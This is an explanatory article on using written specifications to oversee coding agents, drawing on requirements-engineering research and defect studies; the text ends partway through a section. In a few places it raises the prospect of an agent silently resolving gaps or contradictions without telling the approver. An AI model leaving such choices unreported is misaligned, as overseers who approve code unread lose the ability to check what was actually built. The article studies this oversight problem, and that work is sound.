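# Where human specifications fail as oversight of AI-generated software

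## What does it mean to supervise AI coding through a specification?

In supervision by specification, a person states in writing what the software should do, an AI system produces the code, and the person judges the result against that specification, often reading little or none of the code. The AI system is usually a coding agent, which plans, writes, runs and changes code with little human intervention. The specification is the set of requirements that the agent builds from and that people and tests check the software against. Each requirement states one thing that the software must do, must be or must not do.

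In spec-driven development, someone writes or approves a specification before a coding agent implements it. It is usually contrasted with "vibe coding", where a developer describes a goal in a chat, takes whatever code comes back and keeps asking for changes until it seems to work. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the post that launched the company's own toolkit, attributes the failures of vibe coding to the instructions, not the agents' skill. A request such as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves a model to guess at what may be thousands of unstated requirements, and the developer may not discover the wrong guesses until deep into the work. Spec-driven development has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counted 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all dating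 from 2025 or later.

The idea of settling requirements before writing code is much older than language models. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) describe the emphasis on requirements as a pendulum. Planning methods of the 1970s and 1980s put heavy effort into requirements. From the late 1990s, the Agile movement cut them down to "user stories", brief notes of what a user wants, and relied on developers' expertise for the rest. Breaux and Singhal see the pendulum swinging back, because agents have made code easy to produce and automation leaves engineers less able to see it. Under Agile, the developer writing the code filled the gaps in a user story and could ask about them, whereas a coding agent leaves those gaps to the model.

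### From a stated wish to finished code

Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit, breaks the method into steps. The developer installs it, picks a coding agent and gives the agent a series of commands. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* illustrates nine of these commands with an imaginary product called Taskify, a small tool for sharing out tasks in a team.

The first command records ground rules for the whole project, which GitHub calls its constitution. Taskify's constitution includes a rule that the software must validate all user input. The developer then uses the "specify" command to describe in a few sentences what to build and why: five predefined users, three sample projects, tasks that move across columns from To Do to Done, and no login for now. The agent expands this description into a full specification. The agent therefore writes most of the document that will govern the work, while the developer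 supplies the intent and corrects the draft. Next, a "clarify" command has the agent ask about anything it finds underspecified and add the answers to the specification.

The developer first makes technical choices at the "plan" step, naming a database and other technologies, and the agent produces a design. The "checklist" command generates questions about whether the specification is complete, clear and consistent, and a reviewer ticks them off. "Tasks" divides the design into small pieces in order of dependency, and "analyze" looks for conflicts and gaps between the specification, the plan and the task list. "Implement" then writes the code, pausing for permission if any box on the checklist is still empty. The last command, "converge", compares the code with the three documents and adds a new task for each gap. The developer repeats "implement" and "converge" until no gaps remain.

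GitHub offers a shorter path for smaller features: specify, plan, tasks, implement, converge. This path still compares the code with the specification but omits the commands for questioning the specification itself.

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, follows much the same order, with separate files for requirements, design and tasks. In its *Requirements-First Workflow*, the agent writes requirements to a fixed pattern, "WHEN ... THE SYSTEM SHALL ...". In one sample, when a visitor tries to register with an email address that already exists, the system must display an error. A sentence like this can also serve as an acceptance criterion, a condition for accepting the finished software, and a developer or an agent can turn it into a test. Under the workflow, the person is expected to review the requirements for completeness, add missing scenarios and edge cases, confirm that the design is feasible,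 and check the breakdown into tasks. The workflow lists no such duties for the implementation phase. For features that a team understands well, Kiro also has a "Quick Spec" mode, which generates all three files in one pass with no approval gates between them.

GitHub describes the division of labour as "the AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." It still expects developers to look at code, in small changes tied to single tasks instead of thousand-line dumps. But the questions it wants them to ask at each checkpoint mostly concern the documents: whether the specification captures what they want to build, whether the plan allows for real-world constraints, and whether the AI has missed an edge case.

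### The case for this form of oversight

A specification is usually far shorter than the program it describes, so a person can hope to read all of it. It is also written before the code, when a wrong idea is still easy to correct. GitHub advises developers who change course to update the specification, regenerate the plan and let the agent handle the rest. A computer can also check parts of a specification. Amazon recommends its WHEN/SHALL sentences partly because they translate easily into test cases, and adds that people without technical training can follow them. GitHub also notes that large organizations' security policies and compliance rules are often in someone's head or an unread wiki, and that the agent can use them once they are in the specification. Both companies publish tools that depend on this argument, but researchers make similar ones. Breaux and Singhal expect engineering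 effort to move from writing correct code towards expressing and verifying requirements. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls machine-checkable specifications the only scalable safeguard once developers accept code with little or no review.

### What a specification has to achieve

All of this assumes that software which meets its specification will do what people wanted. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers on software requirements, studied the conditions under which that holds. Zave describes the result as a framework that settles exactly what it means to finish requirements engineering. It starts from the idea that requirements concern the world outside the computer. For example, people want a lift to come when they press the button, and the signals from its controller matter only because they make that happen.

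Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. An environment assertion, E, is a fact about the world that holds whatever the software does; Zave and Jackson also call it a domain assumption. A specification, S, describes how the machine must behave at the points where it touches the world, through its sensors, buttons, screens and switches. The three belong together in one relation:

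E, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from E and S. If the world is as E describes it, and the machine behaves as S specifies, then the customer gets R. Jackson insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the world, so any fact it needs must appear in E.

This sense of "specification" is narrower than in spec-driven development, where the word means a whole document. A Spec Kit or Kiro file can mix statements about what people want to be true in the world with instructions for the machine. The relation still applies to such a file, but the reader has to separate the two kinds of statement.

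*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through a small example, the software that controls a zoo turnstile with a coin slot and a lock. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, which means the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. It also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter.

The controller cannot enforce that directly because it cannot sense an entry. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. A locked barrier will not move, so the controller only has to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. This gives a specification that a programmer can implement without knowing anything about zoos: unlock the barrier while coins exceed pushes, and lock it as soon as the two counts are equal. The specification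 also depends on the lock taking effect before the next visitor can push.

In *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), Godfrey, Berry and Trefler of the University of Waterloo teach the relation as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". The distinction between validation and verification matters throughout the supervision of coding agents. Verification checks whether the code meets the specification, while validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. Spec Kit's "converge" is a verification step. Its "clarify" and "checklist" steps serve validation, but they work on the text of the specification and the developer's answers, with no separate access to the zoo.

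### Where supervision can fail

Jackson distinguishes disasters caused by programming errors from those in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the outcome is still wrong. He traces the second kind to requirements that people failed to identify correctly, expressed obscurely, or based on faulty reasoning about the world. The relation shows where each fault enters, and the turnstile is simple enough to illustrate them.

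A specification can omit a requirement. If nobody writes down that the turnstile must refuse coins after closing time, the controller will keep admitting visitors at midnight, as specified. A specification can also include a wrong requirement, such as that payments and entries must alternate, one coin and then one visitor. Jackson and Zave's customer does not ask for this, because a teacher with a school group needs to pay for everyone first.

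Wording can also be unclear. Jackson and Zave point out that no software could guarantee "Anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter" as it stands, because other visitors in the queue or a police cordon might keep a paying visitor out. The zoo means that the machine itself will not stop anyone who has paid, and a human programmer would probably guess that. A sentence is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different software. The author may approve it with one reading in mind while the agent builds another.

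False assumptions are harder to spot, since they concern the world and may appear nowhere in the file. If two visitors can squeeze through on a single push, entries outnumber coins even though the controller's counts are in order. In Jackson's lift example, a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor. The software then cuts the motor, and the car coasts another 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short. If the car coasted 12 inches instead, passengers would face a step of nearly four inches without any error in the software. Assumptions that were true at approval can also become false later. Jackson notes that installing a system changes the world around it, and that changes in traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict.

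Sometimes no specification can meet a customer's requirement. A customer might want the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Jackson observes that conventional lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so meeting this requirement would take different equipment.

In all these cases the code could match its specification line for line, so comparing the two would reveal no problem. The code may also depart from the specification. Verification exists to catch this failure, but whether it does depends on the strength of the check. For example, suppose a turnstile controller unlocks at the first coin and never locks again. A test that inserts one coin, pushes once and checks that the barrier moves will pass. Pushing a second time without paying would expose the defect, but somebody has to think of including that step. A defect that gets past the review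 or test meant to catch it is called an escape.

A programmer who read the code would find the controller that never locks, and one who knew the zoo might also notice the missing closing time. When the person stops reading the code, the specification and the checks have to catch these errors.

### An invoice download

Suppose that a company selling office supplies wants to spare its support staff a monthly chore. Customers' bookkeepers write in for copies of past invoices, and somebody attaches the files to an email one at a time. The company's website already has customer accounts, a sign-in page and a database that holds a PDF of every invoice. A product manager describes the wish to a coding agent, the agent drafts a specification, and after a few edits the manager approves five lines:

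1. A signed-in customer can download their invoices for a date range as one ZIP file.
2. When the customer chooses a start date and an end date, the system shall include every invoice from that period.
3. The ZIP file shall contain each invoice as a PDF named after its invoice number.
4. When the period contains no invoices, the system shall display "No invoices found".
5. When the ZIP file is ready, the system shall email the customer a link to it.

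The agent plans the work, writes the feature and turns the five lines into tests, all of which pass. The manager signs in with a trial account, asks for last quarter's invoices, opens the ZIP file from the emailed link and finds the right PDFs inside. The manager then approves the release without having opened any of the code.

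## What kinds of mistake do human specifications contain?

The manager's five lines may contain mistakes that the tests and the trial download could not reveal, because the agent and the manager both worked from those lines. Since at least the 1970s, engineering companies have recorded the mistakes they find in specifications, and researchers have sorted those records by type.

Most of these studies use some version of four classes: incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous and inconsistent. In the invoice download example, naming each PDF after its invoice number is incorrect if bookkeepers file invoices by order number. The five lines are incomplete because they give no time limit for the emailed link. "Incomplete" is a wider class than omission, since it also covers a requirement that is present but lacks a detail. "Every invoice from that period" is ambiguous because it may mean invoices issued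 in the period or invoices paid in it. Requirements are inconsistent if they cannot all be met. For example, a company rule against emailing links to financial documents would contradict line 5, even if the rule is in another file.

### The record of one project at Bosch

*Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) studied the development of a voltage converter for a mild hybrid car. Of the about 50 people on the project, five were responsible for the system requirements, and at least 30 depended directly on those requirements to develop hardware, software or mechanical parts or to derive tests. The requirements grew in number to around 2,000. Engineers from the relevant field reviewed them, always with a system tester present.

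Over 4.5 years the team filed 588 reports of defects in the system requirements. Reviewers found 509 during requirements review. The other 79 were found later, some only when engineers tested the converter in a vehicle. Langenfeld and colleagues sorted all 588 using the IEEE 830 standard, which lists the qualities of a good specification. They counted 205 incorrect requirements (35%), 154 incomplete (26%), 48 ambiguous (8%) and 31 inconsistent (5%). Most of the rest were hard to modify, hard to trace to their origin or impossible to test.

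Many of these defects were ordinary slips. The engineers wrote requirements with named parameters and kept the values in a database, and in 18 cases nobody had entered the value. In seven more, someone had entered a plausible number so a test could run, and nobody replaced it when the real hardware data arrived. Another 34 requirements applied only to some versions of the converter, but the engineers had not marked them as such. One of these described a cooling fan that some versions did not have.

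All calculation errors counted as incorrect. One requirement capped a voltage at the permitted overshoot instead of at the target voltage plus the overshoot. Seven calculation errors got past review, and each was a wrong sign or a wrong comparison, such as "<" for ">". Such errors are hard to catch when oversight relies on the specification, because an agent that turned the requirement into both code and a test would repeat the error in each, and the test would pass.

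### Which defects got past review

The escape rate for each class is the share of its defects that got past requirements review, calculated by dividing the late defects by all defects in the class. The table omits one report about a missing priority. Repair time covers all work resulting from a late defect, including new code, reviews and tests.

| Class | All defects | Late defects | Escape rate | Average repair time for a late defect |
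|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 205 | 30 | 15% | 12 hours |
| Incomplete | 154 | 19 | 12% | 17 hours |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 7 | 15% | 11 hours |
| Inconsistent | 31 | 9 | 29% | 29 hours |
| Not traceable | 45 | 10 | 22% | 4 hours |
| Not modifiable | 75 | 3 | 4% | 6 hours |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | 0% | – |

Overall, 13% of the known defects escaped. Inconsistencies escaped about twice as often as incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous requirements, and they took the longest to repair. The worst took 86 hours to repair and involved 16 requirements that set interacting conditions on error signals. Langenfeld and colleagues say that reviewers missed it, and the team found it only in system testing, because those requirements were spread over different documents.

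A reader who knows the subject can often spot an incorrect requirement by reading one sentence, but spotting a contradiction means comparing at least two, which may be hundreds of pages apart. A set of n requirements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or nearly two million for 2,000 requirements. Even checking every pair would miss contradictions that arise only among three or more requirements. Suppose one requirement calls for a warning by light or sound, another forbids the light during charging, and a third forbids the sound during charging. Any two of these can be satisfied together, but all three cannot be satisfied during charging.

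Contradictions also undermine the relation E, S ⊢ R. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if S contradicts itself, the relation holds for every requirement R even though no machine could satisfy S. An agent that builds from such a specification must break at least one of its requirements, and unless the agent reports the conflict, the person who approved the specification will not know which one.

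Inconsistencies were still a small part of the trouble at Bosch. Incorrect and incomplete requirements made up 49 of the 79 late defects. Based on average repair times, they took roughly 680 hours to fix, compared with about 260 for the inconsistencies. But Bosch may have had unusually few inconsistencies. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that the product was new and the same requirements engineers stayed throughout, so there was little risk of new requirements clashing with old ones. Someone using an agent to add features to an old system has neither advantage.

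### How firm the Bosch figures are

The escape rate for inconsistencies is based on nine late defects. If the 31 known cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 47%, while the interval for incomplete requirements would run from about 8% to 19%. These intervals overlap slightly, so the ranking is plausible but not secure. Without the 86-hour case, the remaining eight inconsistencies still took about 22 hours to repair on average, so the long repair times do not depend on that case alone. Some of the differences in repair time may reflect when the defects were found, because repairs averaged about 3 hours for defects found soon after review and 23 hours for those found in vehicle tests.

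Sorting the defects required judgement, so Langenfeld and colleagues compared classifications of 16 randomly chosen reports and found agreement on 12 (75%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They call this moderately stable. At that rate, another reader would put about 20 of the 79 late defects in a different class. One person classified the defects from review and another the late ones, so a difference in how they classified could look like a difference in escape rates. A requirements engineer who had been on the project from the start helped both with hard cases, which should have limited the problem.

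A larger difficulty is that the team could report only the defects that somebody discovered. Counting undiscovered defects would raise every escape rate, since each is an escape and also adds to the total. Omissions are probably the most undercounted, because a missing requirement has no sentence for a reviewer to question and no test that could fail. If no inconsistencies remained hidden, it would take 37 undiscovered omissions, in a set of some 2,000 requirements, to push the escape rate for incomplete requirements above that for inconsistencies. Langenfeld and colleagues expected few critical defects to remain, since Bosch and the customer had both tested the converter thoroughly and production was six months away. This is reassuring about failures that testers would notice, but less so about functions that nobody had thought to ask for. Only an experiment with known defects can measure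 how many of those omissions a review misses.

### Why other records show different proportions

Bell and Thayer's *Software Requirements* (1976) found a similar pattern in an older and much larger specification, a 2,500-page document for a missile defence project at the American contractor TRW. Reviewers reported 972 separate problems in two major reviews, in 1973 and 1975. Incorrect requirements made up more than 30% of the problems in both reviews. Inconsistencies stayed between 9% and 10%, while the share of unclear requirements fell from 25.4% to 9.3%, which Bell and Thayer attributed to growing experience. They had expected missing and unclear requirements to dominate the early review, but incorrect ones were already the most common.

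But their "incorrect" class was much broader than Bosch's. It included requirements that were untestable, unnecessary or duplicated, or that left the designers too little freedom. The IEEE standard puts untestable requirements in a separate class. The two studies may therefore resemble each other partly because they used the same label for different sets of mistakes.

Bell and Thayer also ran a smaller study, in which the form used to report problems affected which kinds of mistake were recorded. At the University of California, Los Angeles, one team of students wrote a 48-page specification for a job-matching system, and another team designed the system from it. The designers reported 32 problems. Bell and Thayer classed three of them as inconsistencies, but the students classed none that way, because they regarded contradictory requirements as ambiguous. The form had no box for "incomplete",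 because Bell and Thayer feared that the designers would mostly ask for more detail.

The researchers also searched the document and found open-ended requirements that the designers had not reported, such as "including but not limited to" and lists ending in "etc." They suspected that the designers had missed these gaps because they never had to build the system. A programmer would have had to decide what "etc." meant. In spec-driven development the agent decides, and a person who does not read the code may never learn that it made a choice.

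Omissions were the largest class of defect in specifications for software that managed loan guarantees at Brazil's national development bank. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues, 2017) covers three rounds of these specifications. In the last and largest round, inspectors found 214 defects, including 76 omissions and 46 incorrect facts. Business rules, or links to them, accounted for 21 of the omissions. Ambiguity was the most common defect only in the first round. Kalinowski and colleagues attribute its decline to the writers' growing skill. But from the second round on, they also gave inspectors a new checklist with omission as one of its headings, which may have led inspectors to find more omissions.

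The strongest evidence that specifications leave out requirements comes from failures traced back to their source. In *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality*, Frattini (2024) started with 100 developer and customer issue reports at the telecommunications company Ericsson that experts had attributed to the requirements phase, then ruled out 21 after a closer look. Missing requirements accounted for 53 of the remaining 79 problems, inconsistency for 11, ambiguity for eight and incorrect requirements for only four. Of the 53, 34 led to bugs and 13 to missing features.

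Late discovery alone does not explain this result. Bosch also had 79 late defects, but only 19 were incomplete requirements, while 30 were incorrect ones. Part of the gap may come from labelling, because a single mistake can fit either class. For example, the cooling-fan requirement at Bosch lacked a restriction, so it was false for some converters. Langenfeld and colleagues called it incomplete, but another analyst might have called it incorrect.

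Frattini also interviewed eight Ericsson engineers about their problems with requirements. They complained most often about requirements that prescribed a solution instead of describing the problem. Other recurring complaints were that requirements were too dense, too wordy or combined several demands. A reader can see all of these faults on the page. Missing requirements were not a recurring complaint, although they caused most of the reported failures.

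The level of a requirement also affects which mistakes a reviewer can find. Bosch derived its system requirements from customer requirements, so a reviewer could compare the two. If the customer had forgotten to ask for something, both documents would lack it, and the comparison would not reveal the omission. *Defects in natural language requirement specifications at Mercedes-Benz* (Ott, 2012) looked at requirements closer to the customer. Ott and colleagues at the company categorized more than 5,800 entries from review records, and Ott interviewed 15 quality managers. Consistency, completeness and correctness emerged as the most critical qualities. Langenfeld and colleagues consider the two distributions compatible, although the classes do not match one to one and inconsistencies were considerably more common at Mercedes-Benz. They contrast their own 26% of incomplete requirements with the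 roughly 60% that Lauesen and Vinter traced to unstated demands in two much smaller specifications.

The specification a product manager approves for a coding agent is usually at or near the customer's level. There may be no earlier document to check it against, only the manager's memory of what they wanted. The higher figures for omissions are therefore a better guide to the invoice download than Bosch's 26%, although none of these projects used an agent.

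### What practitioners report

Surveys avoid the problem of sorting old defect reports, but they measure opinion. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries. The answers came from the 2014–15 round of NaPiRE, an international survey series of the same name for people who work with requirements. Each respondent picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common choice, picked by 48%, while 33% picked requirements too abstract to have a single reading and 19% picked inconsistent requirements. Of the 109 respondents who picked incomplete or hidden requirements, 43 said the problem had led to project failure.

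These percentages reflect which problems respondents chose, not how often defects occurred. A respondent could choose omissions because they were frequent, expensive or had once ruined a project. The list also had no entry for incorrect requirements, so the largest class at Bosch could not have come first in the survey. *Req-Space* (2026), a user study of visual tools for reviewing requirements, similarly says that NaPiRE's findings indicate practical concerns and do not measure how well reviews work. The survey does add breadth, since incomplete or hidden requirements ranked among the top three problems for small, medium and large companies, whether they planned projects in advance or used Agile methods.

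Newer data have not settled the proportions. *Description and Comparative Analysis of QuRE* (2025) presents a collection of Mercedes-Benz requirements for developing tools that detect defects. It warns against using the collection to estimate frequencies, because the sampling gave it far more defects than a normal specification, and it says some labels may be debatable or wrong. *A Methodology For Collecting Valid Software Engineering Data* (Basili and Weiss, 1983), which draws on work for the US Naval Research Laboratory and NASA, found that as much as half of the data on software changes could be erroneous unless researchers interviewed the developers who supplied it. It recommended holding these interviews while the project was still running, before memories faded. By that standard, a classification made years later from written reports, as at Bosch, is a rough guide.

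The most consistent finding across the studies is that incorrect and missing requirements are usually the largest classes of defect. Ambiguity tends to be a smaller class, at least once the writers have some experience. Whether incorrect or missing requirements rank first depends heavily on who classified the defects and how they were found.

### Specifications for human readers

All of these figures describe specifications that human engineers read and built from. At Bosch, 85 reported defects lay in the wording of a requirement, and reviewers caught all of them. Langenfeld and colleagues considered most of them cosmetic, because readers would take the intended meaning instead of the literal one. One requirement described the power control unit reaching a certain voltage, when the unit's output should reach it. An engineer on the project would hardly notice the slip. The exceptions were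 ambiguous words such as "average", which two engineers could calculate from different sets of samples and both get believable results.

Coding agents can also understand a clumsy sentence, but they may lack the knowledge that helped the engineers. Frattini's interviewees reported that poor requirements did less harm when the person using them had helped to write them, had experience or could talk to the author. An agent has to rely on the files it receives and any questions it thinks to ask. If its guesses differ from those of an experienced engineer, a class of defect that did little harm at Bosch could do serious harm, while one that did serious harm there could do little.

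The repair times may change too. An agent can rewrite code in minutes, whereas the Bosch team had to repeat work on hardware and in vehicles. But somebody still has to discover the defect, and Bosch's 13% escape rate came from reviews that included domain engineers and a tester. The invoice feature had one product manager, who made a few edits. The agent wrote the draft, so the five lines could contain its mistakes as well as the manager's, and the industrial records cover only human mistakes.

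## Why do people leave requirements out, and what does a coding model do with the gap?

Most of the failures Frattini traced at Ericsson began with a requirement that nobody had written down. People seldom leave a requirement out on purpose. Some requirements seem too obvious to mention, while others concern cases the writer never pictured or facts about the world that nobody checked. A few do not exist until somebody builds the software or starts using it. In each case, the programmer or the model has to decide what the code does.

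### Things people take for granted

A tacit requirement is one that users or experts take for granted and so never state. In *Preventing Requirement Defects*, Lauesen and Vinter (2001) measured how much trouble such requirements caused at Brüel & Kjær, a Danish maker of instruments for measuring sound and vibration. They studied a program that locates the sources of noise in an object such as a washing machine. Its 20-page specification explained the reason for each requirement. A few months after release, the program had about 800 defect reports. They took every fourth report, interviewed the developers and classed 107 of the 200 as requirement defects, meaning that the program worked as its programmers intended but did not suit its users or the software around it.

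They then worked out where each requirement had gone wrong. In 45 cases, nobody had written the requirement down or passed it on in any other way. People at the company had known about 21 of these requirements but had ignored or forgotten them, and nobody had recognised the other 24. In another 24 cases, a developer knew about an unwritten requirement but implemented it incorrectly. Together, these 69 cases made up about 60% of the requirement defects. Developers had implemented a written requirement incorrectly in only 14 cases, and the written requirement itself was wrong in eight.

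One developer knew that users might measure a grid of points in a Z-shaped order, an S-shaped order or any order they liked. The program had one button for Z and one for S, and leaving both unpressed meant free order. Users looked for a third button for free order. Lauesen and Vinter point out that an acceptance test covering every written requirement would have missed tacit defects like this one.

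The 60% comes from one product, and almost 70% of its requirement defects concerned ease of use, which is hard to describe in advance, so the share could be lower for software with little user interface. But the study also found, as at Bosch, that readers' knowledge can make up for a poor specification. An inspection of the 20 pages had predicted 84 problems with wrong, missing or ambiguous requirements, but only two matched defects in the sample. Most of the others never led to a defect report, because the developers already understood what the users needed.

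### Special cases that nobody lists

Other omitted requirements are implied by what the customer did ask for. Berry, Lucena and colleagues, in *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, give the example of a calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Adding exponentiation would make it a different calculator, so they call exponentiation a scope-determining requirement. A check for division by zero adds no new feature, but division cannot work correctly without it. They call this check a scope-determined requirement because the customer committed to it by asking for division.

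Berry and colleagues recommend looking for scope-determined requirements by asking what else each requirement, and each combination of requirements, needs to work. The analyst adds the answers to the list and repeats the exercise until a round turns up nothing new, since exceptions can have exceptions of their own. They warn that this does not guarantee a complete list, because thinking of the right cases still takes skill and luck.

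In *Distribution of Requirements Defects*, Berry (2021) counts defect tickets from one company and attributes 51 of 66 defects in projects planned in advance, and 60 of 68 in Agile projects, to missing scope-determined requirements. The counts appear in lecture slides, which do not name the company or explain how Berry chose and classified the tickets. The other eight Agile defects came from missing scope-determining requirements, leaving none classed as ordinary programming mistakes. That would be very unusual for a full defect list, so Berry may have examined a selection or misclassified some bugs.

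Missing requirements accounted for a smaller share of problems in a better-documented case. Daniel Isaacs, a master's student of Berry's, studied a project at his own workplace, where developers had to copy a product from a company his employer had bought. Their whole specification was "Mimic this Webpage." Within three months of delivery, testers had filed 681 tickets. Isaacs examined the first 100 and attributed 37 to missing requirements and 63 to programming mistakes. The developers could have checked the original page for the right behaviour at any time, but only for situations they thought of.

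Patient work can uncover most special cases before coding starts. Lihua Ou, another of Berry's students, wrote a user's manual as the specification for a drawing program and went through eleven versions before designing anything. This took nearly five months instead of the planned two, but the project still finished on time. Only three revisions followed during implementation, all minor. However, Ou's customer was Berry, who had seen several prototypes and knew exactly what he wanted.

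### Facts about the world and needs that appear late

Some missing requirements depend on how the software's surroundings behave. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related, and traced each to a human error and then to a flaw in the way people worked. Some of the faulty programs lacked a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors in which people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components came mostly from poor communication between teams, such as when nobody had told the programmers how a piece of hardware behaved.

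NASA's Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, reviewed 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nearly all in aerospace. In 40% of them, the software lacked code for the situation it met. Only 16% involved traditional programming errors. In one 2007 incident, the F-22 fighter's software could not handle crossing the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement for this, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem. The 40% figure is a hindsight judgement about well-known failures, so it does not measure how often ordinary software lacks code it needs.

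People may also discover a need only while building the software. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argued against the view that a specification should be complete before implementation begins. The Brüel & Kjær project shows why completing it first may not be possible. Its developers dropped one written requirement because the graphics package they had bought did not support it. Halfway through development, the company saw a possible new market in microphones moved by robots, which required a measurement the specification did not mention.

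Spacecraft teams keep discovering requirements even after launch. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski studied reports of unexpected behaviour during tests of two Mars rovers. Of the 218 reports that led engineers to change the flight software, 46 involved a missing or incomplete requirement. One such requirement was that a component wait until a motor had finished its first movement. On seven spacecraft already in flight, 11 of the 44 critical problems that led to software changes also involved a missing or incomplete requirement. In one, a spacecraft lost its orientation when a cloud of debris blinded it. Four of the 11 followed the failure or wear of hardware, so even a perfect review before launch might not have revealed what the software would need. These counts are more reliable than Berry's because both researchers classified every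 report and then settled their differences, a method they describe in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003).

Requirements also emerge gradually in ordinary commissions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between clients and programmers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. On average, 69% of the requirements that were missing from the first request but came up later did so in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. Early questions can therefore recover many missing requirements, but nearly a third of those in the study took longer to emerge.

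### An experiment with 72 developers

Human programmers also fill gaps without telling anyone. At one company that Berry and colleagues describe, developers invented missing requirements, often choosing whatever made their work easier. They stopped reporting these choices because colleagues resented the changes. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on what happens when a language model writes the code, and how much a fuller specification helps.

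The 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering within the previous five years. Each received one of two short programming tasks, in which Onagh and Nayebi had deliberately left gaps. One task was to write a Python function that suggests meeting times, given the day's calendar and the meeting's length. The times had to respect "typical working hours", which the description did not define. The other task was to check whether limited resources could meet a set of requests.

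They assigned participants at random to three equal groups, balanced for skill in Python and experience with language models. One group could start prompting the model straight away. Another first had to fill in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last group had a full template, which also asked for:

- invariants, properties that must hold in every valid run
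- negative requirements, which state what the software must not do
- edge cases
- tie-breaking rules for choosing between valid results

Each participant used the free version of ChatGPT-4o, wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the code passed them. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each submission that neither the participants nor the model had seen. The table's percentages for each type of failure are the average share of hidden tests of that type that a submission failed.

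| Measure | No specification | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Submissions that passed every test | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Invariant violations | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Constraint omissions | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge-case failures | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
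| Tie-breaking failures | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

Without a specification, the average submission passed all its author's tests but failed about two thirds of the hidden ones. The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full template by 47.2%. The differences remained when Onagh and Nayebi controlled for the number, length and type of prompts, so extra prompting effort alone does not explain them.

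The full template helped much more with invariants than with constraints, and even with it, submissions failed about half of the constraint tests. One likely reason is that a careful person can often work out an invariant from the task itself, such as the rule that a checker must never hand out more resources than exist. A constraint such as the hours of the working day is a fact about a particular customer. A template can prompt people to state it, but they still have to know it, and participants who wrote down the wrong hours would have done no better than those who wrote nothing.

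Participants also did not always pass their written requirements on to the model. Those with the full template included on average 60% of their specification in their prompts, compared with 45% for those with the short template. Across the two groups, participants who carried over more of their specification failed 14.06 tests on average, and the others failed 19.46, but this difference was not statistically significant once Onagh and Nayebi adjusted for other factors. In spec-driven development, the agent reads the specification file directly, which should reduce these omissions.

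Onagh and Nayebi also looked at which kinds of statement helped most. Specifications that contained invariants had 2.62 times the odds of passing a hidden test, and so did those that contained negative requirements. Even the margins of error are identical, which suggests that the same people wrote both kinds. The full template asked for both and the short one for neither, so the comparison largely repeats the difference between the groups and cannot show whether either kind would help on its own.

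### How well participants judged the code

Before the hidden tests, participants estimated how their code would perform. Those without a specification expected to pass roughly 57% of the tests but passed only 35%. People who approve code because it looks finished and its tests pass could easily overestimate it too.

Participants with the full template underestimated their pass rate by 22 points, expecting about 43% and achieving 66%. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but these participants' estimates were as far off as those of participants without a specification. Participants with the short template were the most accurate, overestimating by less than six points on average. Underestimating is the safer error for someone deciding whether to release software, since it leads to more checking. But the result does not show that a full specification helps people tell good code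 from bad. Filling in a long list of things that could go wrong may simply have made the participants more pessimistic.

### What happened when a requirement changed

After handing in their code, participants received a new requirement. In one task, Friday meetings could no longer start after 15:00, and in the other, at least one resource had to stay free. Participants with a template updated their specification before changing the code.

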